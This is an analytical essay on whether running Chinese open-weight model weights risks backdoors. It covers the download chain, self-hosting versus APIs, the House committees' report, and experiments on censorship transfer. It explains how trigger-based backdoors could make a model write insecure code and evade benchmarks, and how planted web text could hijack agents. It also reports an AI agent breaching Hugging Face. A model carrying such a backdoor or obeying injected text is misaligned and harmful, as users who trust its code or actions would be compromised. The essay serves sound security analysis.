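# Backdoor and Security Concerns about Running Chinese AI Model Weights

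## What it means to run a Chinese model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer usually keeps the training data private. Chinese companies now release many of the strongest open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) reports that, by its measures, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in capability in late 2024 and in total downloads in summer 2025. Western researchers routinely study these models and use them as cheap components in other experiments.

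Some officials and analysts worry that a Chinese developer, or someone who tampers with a copy, could hide harmful behaviour in the weights. How much researchers should change their practices in response depends partly on what a download contains and what it can do once it is running.

### The main families and who uses them

Four families of Chinese models come up most often. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. It comes in many sizes, some small enough to run on a single graphics card. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is best known for a few very large models. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Z.ai makes GLM. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019 as Zhipu AI.

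The ranking of Chinese open-weight models changes every few months. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. It published those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), on the Chinese site IThome, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agent work, and lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 among the model's current rivals. Alibaba previewed the very large Qwen3.8 in July and promised to publish its weights, according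 to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

Qwen is the Chinese model family that researchers use most. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text papers for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the papers that used several model families, almost level with OpenAI's GPT at 64.6%. DeepSeek appeared in 26.2% and Kimi in 4.8%. Those shares include papers from China, where researchers favour Chinese models. Among papers that used only one family and had no visible link to China, Dunivin estimated that the chance of the family being Chinese and open-weight rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026. The real 2026 figure may well be higher, since about 60% of that year's papers that used only Qwen lacked the data on authors' countries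 that the estimate needed.

Download counts are larger but less informative. Lambert and Brand counted 942.1 million downloads of Qwen by March 2026, about twice the total for Meta's Llama. Automated software tests inflate such counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one. Their figure for derivative models (models fine-tuned or otherwise adapted from another) is more useful. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of the new ones in February 2026, so a problem in a Qwen base model could spread to many models with other names.

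### What is in the download

Kimi K3, for example, is listed on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, as 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes. Nearly all of that data is in 96 weight files, most of them around 17 gigabytes. They use a format called safetensors, which holds arrays of numbers and no programs, whereas some older formats can carry code. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored at four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is roughly the whole download.

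The remaining files are tiny by comparison. A 7-kilobyte configuration file describes the model's architecture, so that software can put the numbers in the right places. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each piece an integer; Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The repository also contains several Python files, which are ordinary executable code. The instructions on the model's official page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, turn on an option named `trust_remote_code`, which lets the loading library run Python from the repository on the user's own computer. The page for the newer model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the same instruction.

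The small files deserve attention because changing one can alter a model's behavior without altering its weights. After the release, someone proposed replacing K3's custom tokenizer with a standard file that needs no special code. A user compared the two on 1,016 test strings and found no difference in how they encoded ordinary text. But the replacement ignored a setting that prevents outside text from being read as a control marker. If a user's message or a web page the model was reading contained the characters of the end-of-message marker, the new tokenizer turned them into the real marker. The proposal looks like an honest compatibility fix with a bad side effect.

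### From the developer to a laboratory's machine

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 and published it on 27 July 2026. Until then, Moonshot's staff could shape the model, as could anyone who had broken into its systems or planted material in its training data. Every later copy includes the effects of what they did.

Hugging Face then holds the files under Moonshot's account. Moonshot can replace them at any time, as could someone who stole its login or, in principle, Hugging Face itself. Outsiders can only propose changes, as with the tokenizer. A careful user records the exact version and the files' checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from the contents. Comparing checksums shows whether two downloads are identical, but not whether the original was clean.

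Outsiders can, however, publish copies. One account has posted a full duplicate of an earlier Kimi model (Hugging Face, *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*). An individual user, hudabey, offers K3 converted to a format popular for running models locally (*Kimi-K3-GGUF*). Some accounts repackage models in bulk. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models altered to remove refusals, found that busy repackagers such as mradermacher do not distinguish between Chinese and Western models.

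Few laboratories can run K3's full 1.56 terabytes of weights, so many will want a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for compressing and fine-tuning models, offers a 594-gigabyte copy with roughly one bit per weight and an 861-gigabyte copy with two. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports accuracy of about 78.9% and 90% for these copies. Quantisation changes most of the stored numbers, so the copies' checksums cannot match Moonshot's, and users have to trust Unsloth or repeat the conversion. The maker of a copy can change other things too. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes how the company worked with the Kimi team to fix an earlier model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, which presumably helped users.

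Finally the copy reaches the laboratory, where administrators and anyone else with write access to the disks could alter the files. The developers of the inference software, which loads the weights and does the computation, could change the model's output. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, the smallest version ran on four Nvidia B200 processors, which is expensive but within reach of a well-funded group.

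Moonshot's role ends when it publishes the model files. A laboratory that replaced Kimi with an American open-weight model would remove Moonshot from the chain, but the later steps would be the same.

### Self-hosting compared with an app or API

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on owned or rented hardware that the user controls, so prompts do not go to the developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran an eight-bit version on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check its setup.

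When someone uses a developer's app or its API (the interface through which other programs send requests), their text goes to the developer's servers and the answer comes back. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that each API call carries the question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3 model, to a company that Chinese law obliges to assist state intelligence work. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's API sends out pieces of its own code with every call. Bans on Chinese AI apps address this exposure, and self-hosting removes it. Users can also have an American or European cloud company run the weights. Their prompts then go to that company, and they have to rely on that company to say which copy it is running.

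A developer can change the model behind its API at any time, and could in principle give different customers different answers. Downloaded weights don't change, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model a year later. The researcher can also examine the model's internal workings. CAISI chose not to use Z.ai's API and cautioned that tests through it might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards.

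The claim that self-hosted weights cannot send data anywhere follows from what they are. When a user enters a prompt, the inference software turns it into a sequence of integers $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and uses the weights $\theta$ to compute

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Nothing in this arithmetic can open a file or a network connection. The Python files that come with a model are another matter, since they are programs and can do whatever the user's account permits, and the same goes for the inference software.

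A model that runs offline can still do harm through the text it produces. If it writes code with a planted flaw and a researcher copies that code into a live system, that system will contain the flaw.

The risk grows when the model runs as an agent. The weights still produce only text, but a surrounding program carries out the actions that text requests. If the model writes a line requesting a web address, the program fetches it, and private data can leave inside the address. Credentials such as passwords and access keys can also give the agent access to code repositories or email. Moonshot promotes K3 for this sort of work, describing long coding sessions in which the model operates terminal tools with minimal human oversight. Running a model locally is therefore least reassuring for the jobs that the newest models are built to do. For those jobs, limits on which sites the surrounding program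 may contact and which keys it holds protect the user.

### Backdoors and three other dangers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, date or topic. Otherwise, the model behaves much as a clean one would. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a prompt names a certain organisation, and then leave out a security check. If it wrote careless code for everyone, that would be a fault but not a backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. As Fedasiuk notes, such a model can pass the leading safety benchmarks, because a test that never includes the trigger measures only the clean behaviour.

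Arguments about Chinese models often run four dangers together:

| Danger | Who causes it | Where it sits | Is it in the developer's own release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer backdoor | The organisation that trained and released the model | The weights | Yes |
| Tampered copy | Someone between the developer and the user | The weights, tokenizer or prompt format of a re-upload | No |
| Malicious code shipped with a model | Whoever wrote or altered the accompanying files, often under a borrowed name | Python files, or weight formats that can carry code | Only if the developer or an intruder put it there |
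| Ordinary weakness | Nobody on purpose | The model's training | Yes |

Tampered copies, developer backdoors and malicious code mostly need different remedies. Comparing a copy's checksums with those of the developer's release reveals tampering, but it doesn't detect a backdoor the developer put there. Refusing to run a repository's code, or running it on an isolated machine, is standard software security and deals with most malicious code.

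Ordinary weaknesses include poor resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse, and to agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it. This is a concern for the public, though CAISI adds that anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway. Jailbreaks are hardly a threat to a researcher who is the only user of a model on a closed machine, but hijacking becomes a threat if the researcher lets the model read email.

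Fedasiuk's own article blurs the categories. He describes backdoors in weights, says that the problem is not theoretical, and supports this with a finding by the security firm Protect AI of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. He then warns that organisations building on Chinese base models may inherit deliberately engineered backdoors. But anyone can upload files to Hugging Face, so Protect AI's count is a reason to be careful about what one downloads and from whom. It does not measure how often Chinese developers, or any others, train backdoors into their weights. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model has no backdoor because its safetensors file cannot run code. That rules out one way of attacking the user's computer, but it does not show what the model was trained to do.

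## The case for restricting Chinese weights

Only Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot know exactly how they trained their models, and all three answer to a government that the United States treats as a rival. The fullest public argument for restricting the models on those grounds is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page joint report released on 20 November 2026 by the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. It is the work of the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The Select Committee had already published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025.

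The argument, pieced together from these reports and related letters, has four steps. Chinese law can compel a company to help the intelligence services. Nobody outside the company can certify that its weights are free of backdoors. After release, a model spreads into other products, where it is hard to trace. Removing it once businesses rely on it is slow and costly. Someone can accept this argument without believing that any particular Chinese model contains a backdoor, as long as they believe that one might and that finding out late would be expensive.

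### The duty to assist intelligence work

The claim about compulsion usually rests on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in a widely used English translation. They must also keep secret what they know of that work, so a company asked to help could not legally warn its users. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request help directly.

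Lawyers disagree about how much this law requires. Murray Scot Tanner, writing in Lawfare in 2017, read it broadly, saying it obliged companies and individuals to help with a wide range of intelligence work. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment maker, gave US regulators a declaration in which two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not empower the state to make a manufacturer plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording of the statutes was largely irrelevant, because the Party and the state can pressure a company whatever the statutes allow. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School took a similar view in 2024. He thought that critics made too much of Article 7, but that the state's unchecked power would worry him with or without it.

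Clarke and Daum seem right that the article proves little by itself. A duty to "support" intelligence work fits handing over data more naturally than sabotaging a product, though the wording doesn't rule out sabotage. The timing of an order also matters for downloadable weights. If Moonshot received one in 2027, it could alter the next version of its model, which a laboratory would probably want, but not the file that the laboratory had downloaded in 2026.

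The Select Committee's DeepSeek report applied the argument from Chinese law mostly to data. SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) recounts that the committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and an "open-source intelligence asset" that sends Americans' data to China. That data flows through the app and website, and self-hosting stops it. The committee also accused DeepSeek of copying American models and using export-controlled chips, but those complaints concern how the company built its model, not what happens to someone who runs it.

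The committee's complaint about censorship does apply to downloaded weights, because DeepSeek trained some of the censorship into the model. The committee reasoned that outsiders cannot see how much control the Chinese state exercises, so they must assume that the model's answers serve Beijing. This leaves the developer to prove otherwise, and it is hard to see how any developer could. The committee recommended that the federal government stop buying Chinese models and keep them off its devices.

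### What ordinary evaluations may miss

The last of the joint report's five findings comes closest to describing a backdoor risk. The committees found that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a small news site's article based on roughly the first 20 pages, lists some of the evidence. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This fits the finding well, because a test that left out those topics would have missed the difference.

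The other evidence is about misuse. The committees cite assessments that Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits without human help, and they report that its refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. In their foreword, the chairmen also cite an attacker who broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about criminals using open weights. But a rule against American companies running the weights would not stop criminals from downloading them, and none of this evidence suggests that the models work against the people who host them.

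The broader claim that nobody can certify weights as clean depends on how well detection methods work. If it is true, it also applies to American open-weight models whose developers keep the training data private. Chinese models differ because of the state's power over their developers, so the lack of certification is a reason to restrict Chinese models in particular only if the argument about compulsion succeeds.

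### Tracing a model and taking it out

The committees looked at three companies. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding platform, in April 2026, and to the food-delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff, who also reviewed written responses and records of internal evaluations. Airbnb and Anysphere were already publicly linked to Chinese models when the inquiry began. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases show how companies come to use Chinese models, but they can't be used to estimate how many companies do so.

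Anysphere's flagship model, Composer 2, is the best example of a model that is hard to trace. Anysphere built it on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the public learned of the connection only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, so customers had been using it without knowing. The chairmen warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Qwen is the starting point for most new derivative models, so there must be many less prominent cases.

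Chinese models can also influence other models without supplying any of their weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data, and gives Inkling as an example. The American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling itself, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists it among the American alternatives. A provenance rule based only on the origin of a model's weights would miss this influence.

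Spending records don't help much in tracing the use of Chinese models either. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US-based servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that it had neither paid nor contracted with any Chinese developer. Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, leaves out such private hosting. Uren (2026) notes in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* that the committees think this data could "drastically understate" how widely American companies use the models.

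The evidence that removing Chinese models is slow is weaker. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash's full answer suggests that it could stop using Chinese models fairly easily if it knew where they were, although the headlines focused on the six-month figure.

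### The Huawei and ZTE precedent

The chairmen's main historical comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. In 2020 Congress created a program to "rip and replace" the equipment, but did not fully fund it until the end of 2024, when total funding reached about $5 billion. The chairmen draw a similar comparison with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

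The comparison fits the way the products spread. A rural carrier choosing a radio and a start-up choosing a base model both see the price and the performance, while most of any harm to national security falls on other people. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies to go on ignoring security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, warnings alone will not change much, which is a fair argument for rules.

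The comparison with Huawei works less well for what the seller can do after the sale. A carrier that installs Huawei equipment normally relies on Huawei for software updates and support, and the equipment handles other people's calls and data all day. Huawei could in principle change how the equipment behaves years later. Moonshot has no such access to a file on someone else's disk. Any sabotage would have to be in the weights on the day of release, survive whatever fine-tuning the user does, and remain inactive until triggered.

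The chairmen argue that Chinese AI models are harder to remove than telecom equipment, because a crew can find a radio on a tower and take it down, whereas a renamed derivative of a model could be anywhere. They are right that derivatives are harder to find, but replacing one is much easier than rebuilding a phone network, since it means loading a different model and testing the system again. A research group may also have to rerun experiments, which is a nuisance when a published result depends on one particular model.

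### Dependence without a backdoor

Part of the case would hold even if no Chinese release contained a backdoor. In a June report, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage, builds its ideology and any security flaws into foreign systems, and gives Chinese intelligence more to attack, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). The point about flaws is a good one, because if thousands of products share a base model with an accidental weakness, anyone who discovers it can exploit it in all of them. But the same would be true if they all shared an American model.

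The joint report describes the leverage as deliberate. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help developers sustain heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) likens giving the weights away and then selling the products and services around them to Huawei's old method.

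Beijing may be less settled on this than the chairmen suggest. The chairmen themselves note that it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and, in his next point, for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. A cut-off would hurt users who had planned on the next version, but they could keep using the version they had already downloaded. Beijing would therefore have less leverage over a laboratory that is content to keep using an old model.

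### The evidence and the recommendations

Readers can check much of the joint report's case because it includes the companies' accounts of their own use, Chinese policy documents and military procurement records. One July tender, for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility, required DeepSeek. The tender shows that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, but it shows little about what the models contain.

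The committees also received classified briefings, attached a classified annex, and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. They consulted leading American AI developers, who know the technology well but compete with the Chinese models. Neither the published findings nor the press accounts of them name a Chinese release in which anyone has found a developer backdoor. The annex may contain more, but people without a security clearance cannot assess it. The public faced much the same problem with the 2012 report on Huawei and ZTE, which also had a classified annex.

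The chairmen's language softened as the inquiry went on. In April they told Airbnb that American companies using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In their July letter to DoorDash, they accepted that companies have practical reasons to choose Chinese models and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). By November, IANS reports, the committees acknowledged that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China.

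The report's 12 recommendations resemble the July letter more than the April one. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, and they asked President Trump to give its developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products. They propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

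The proposed bans cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal part. A private laboratory outside those areas could keep using Qwen. A university group working under a federal contract would need a waiver, apparently even to run Qwen on a machine with no network connection, because the ban depends on who developed a model, not on how someone runs it.

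## The case that locally run weights are safe enough

Opponents of broad limits on Chinese models think that where a model runs matters more than who made it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, according to Semafor. By that standard, a Qwen model on a university's own machine is about as safe as any other open-weight model run there.

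Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known person to take this side. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called it a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor. He said companies can customise the model and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. He also said that outsiders expose weaknesses in open models by examining them, and that a world relying on one model would be easier to attack. Huang expects free AI to increase demand for Nvidia's chips, so he has a commercial reason to play down the risk.

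Three days after that interview, on 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Microsoft, Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open models give start-ups and universities cheaper access, keep a few firms from controlling the technology, and improve security because more researchers can find and fix flaws, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

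The letter is weaker support for Chinese models than it may seem. It doesn't directly mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out, so the signatories were not vouching for Kimi or Qwen. About 200 smaller technology companies addressed the matter more directly in their own letter. According to The Week's *AI*, they argued that restrictions would not stop open-weight models from spreading but would weaken the American start-ups that use them. This argument is about the effects of restrictions, so it would hold even if the models carried some risk.

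### One file for every user

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls for limits on Chinese models but grants that weights running on American hardware send no data to China and leave Beijing no API to manipulate. Jason Martin, a researcher at the AI security firm HiddenLayer, goes further in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. "There's nothing intrinsic in the weights that says it's going to compromise you," he said. The article concludes that Qwen and DeepSeek pose the same technical problems as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, since users of any of them have to check that they have the right file and be wary of unvetted derivatives. Martin's point is less reassuring for agents, because they act on what the model writes.

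A stronger argument is that everyone who downloads published weights gets the same file, whereas an API lets a company single out one customer. To sabotage one laboratory through Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to put a backdoor into every copy before it knew who would download the model, and choose a trigger that the laboratory would eventually enter. Moonshot could not watch the prompts to see whether the backdoor worked, or repair it if it didn't, and the evidence would stay on other people's disks for years.

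Agents are an exception. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, the attacker can put it on a web page that the laboratory's agent is likely to read, and so choose the victim and the moment of attack long after release. Frequent updating also weakens the argument, because each new version gives the developer another chance to insert a backdoor. An old model on a machine with no outside connection is much harder to target.

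### What outside inspection can catch

Supporters of the industry letter compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet, but open weights are much harder to inspect. A programmer can find a line that sends a password to a stranger by reading the source code, whereas nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way. Outsiders also rarely have the training data, which might contain the examples that created a backdoor.

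Outsiders can still run the model, and heavy use tests it for backdoors to some extent. If a trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a million, a billion prompts will set it off about a thousand times, and someone may notice. But users will almost certainly never enter a trigger made of twenty random characters. Wide use therefore makes a crude backdoor hard to hide but does very little to expose a carefully designed one. Users who set off a backdoor would also have to recognise it, and a missing security check in a block of code looks like an ordinary mistake.

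### The developer's reputation

Chinese developers need foreign users to trust them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that being open was necessary "for people to use our models". Moonshot also hopes to earn money from the weights it gives away. According to Just Security, K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If someone found a backdoor in K3, many of those customers would leave, and other Chinese developers would probably lose business too.

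How much this deters a developer depends on the size of that loss and on the chance that someone finds the backdoor and proves it was deliberate. The loss would be enormous, but the chance of proof may be small, because a developer could blame bad training data for almost anything a model does. So the reputation argument depends on outsiders being able to detect backdoors.

It also fits a company acting on its own better than one acting under orders, since the company would lose customers for intelligence that went to the state. But the House chairmen believe Beijing wants the world to build on Chinese models. If they are right, the state also has a reason for restraint, because a public scandal over one model would damage the whole plan. Beijing might accept that risk for an exceptionally valuable target, but most university laboratories are not that valuable.

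### Training out censorship and training out a backdoor

Ryan Fedasiuk, a critic of Chinese AI who warned about backdoors in the article discussed earlier, gives some support to Huang's point about customisation. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), he told the news site Rest of World that users can train censorship out of a model after its release.

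In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published an experiment on whether censorship passes from one model to another through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and then checked whether GPT-OSS-120B had also picked up DeepSeek's censorship. Albergotti (2026) reported the experiment in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The headline is misleading, because CTGT didn't remove anything from a Chinese model.

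When GPT-OSS got a finance problem wrong, CTGT located the first faulty step and inserted a short hint from DeepSeek. GPT-OSS continued from there, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens of its own corrected answer. For comparison, CTGT trained another copy using hints that GPT-OSS had written itself. None of the training material touched on topics sensitive in China.

To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere, so that a question about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, had a counterpart about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100. Their scores closely matched 96 human ones, with a correlation of 0.948, according to the post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, *Distilling DeepSeek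 into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. As Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* explains, CTGT subtracted the average score from 100 to get an avoidance score $A$, and then calculated

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{China}} - A_{\text{control}}.$$

DeepSeek's avoidance score was 71.21 on Chinese topics and 25.76 on other topics, a gap of 45.45 points. GPT-OSS had a gap of 0.43 before it was trained on finance material from DeepSeek and −1.39 afterward. Gorlla describes every student model as within one point of its starting model. Penligent's figures imply a change of nearly two points, but in the opposite direction from DeepSeek's censorship.

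Readers of Gorlla's post objected that finance lessons were unlikely to have taught the model anything about Tiananmen Square. Gorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result but wanted data to support it. The objection isn't entirely fair, because earlier experiments had shown a student model picking up its teacher's traits from unrelated material, even lists of numbers. Researchers saw this mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not, so a pair that did would be a harder test. CTGT planned next to pair a Chinese teacher with a Chinese-origin student such as Qwen. Penligent adds that CTGT did not test any security-relevant behaviour. The experiment is therefore mildly reassuring for a group that uses DeepSeek to help train an American model, but it provides no evidence about backdoors for a group that runs DeepSeek itself.

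Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 by retraining it, and called the result R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a 70-billion-weight version resisted censorship at full precision, but that a quantised (compressed) copy gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Compression brought back some of the censorship even though Perplexity knew exactly which behaviour it wanted to remove. That should worry laboratories that can only afford to run quantised copies.

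A user trying to remove a hidden backdoor has even less information to work with. To remove censorship, a user can write questions about Tiananmen Square, train the model on better answers, and ask again to see whether the training worked, but none of this is possible for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model based on how it answers the training examples. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor never causes a wrong answer, so the training doesn't directly correct it. Fine-tuning might still weaken the backdoor by accident, but backdoors can survive later training.

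Researchers who study backdoors normally avoid this difficulty by planting backdoors themselves. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), for example, tested whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student by giving each model the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing how often it refused. CTGT's matched pairs use much the same method, which works only if the tester knows what to put in the prompt.

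### How much "none documented" shows

According to Shopifreaks, Viola Zhou found that nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model (*Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models*, Rest of World, 4 August 2026). Albergotti had written a week earlier that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of backdoors. The House committees' published findings from November don't include a case either.

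How reassuring this is depends on how likely a search was to find anything. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model contains a backdoor, and that the testing so far had only a 5% chance of finding one and making it public. After hearing that nobody has found one, they should lower their estimate to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90} \approx 9.5\%,$$

which is hardly a change at all. If the testing had a 90% chance of success, the estimate would fall to about 1%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the real chance of detection is probably closer to the low figure for a well-hidden backdoor.

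One reason is that few organisations have looked. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The UK's AI Security Institute has existed since 2023, but its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model was of Kimi K3. CAISI has published several reports on Chinese models, and HiddenLayer found no country-specific backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, but this is little testing for models that people have downloaded hundreds of millions of times.

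The lack of a known backdoor in a Chinese model is some evidence of safety. Many people in Washington would like to find one, and a crude one would probably have come to light by now. The 10% starting estimate also needs justification. So far it rests on what Beijing could order and might want, without any example of a developer planting a backdoor.

### GLM-5.2 and the attack on Hugging Face

The best practical argument for keeping access to Chinese weights comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system. The agent stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models that people download from its site.

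Hugging Face wanted AI models to work through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. The work took hours when it would usually have taken days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the chief executive, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the account is specific and credible.

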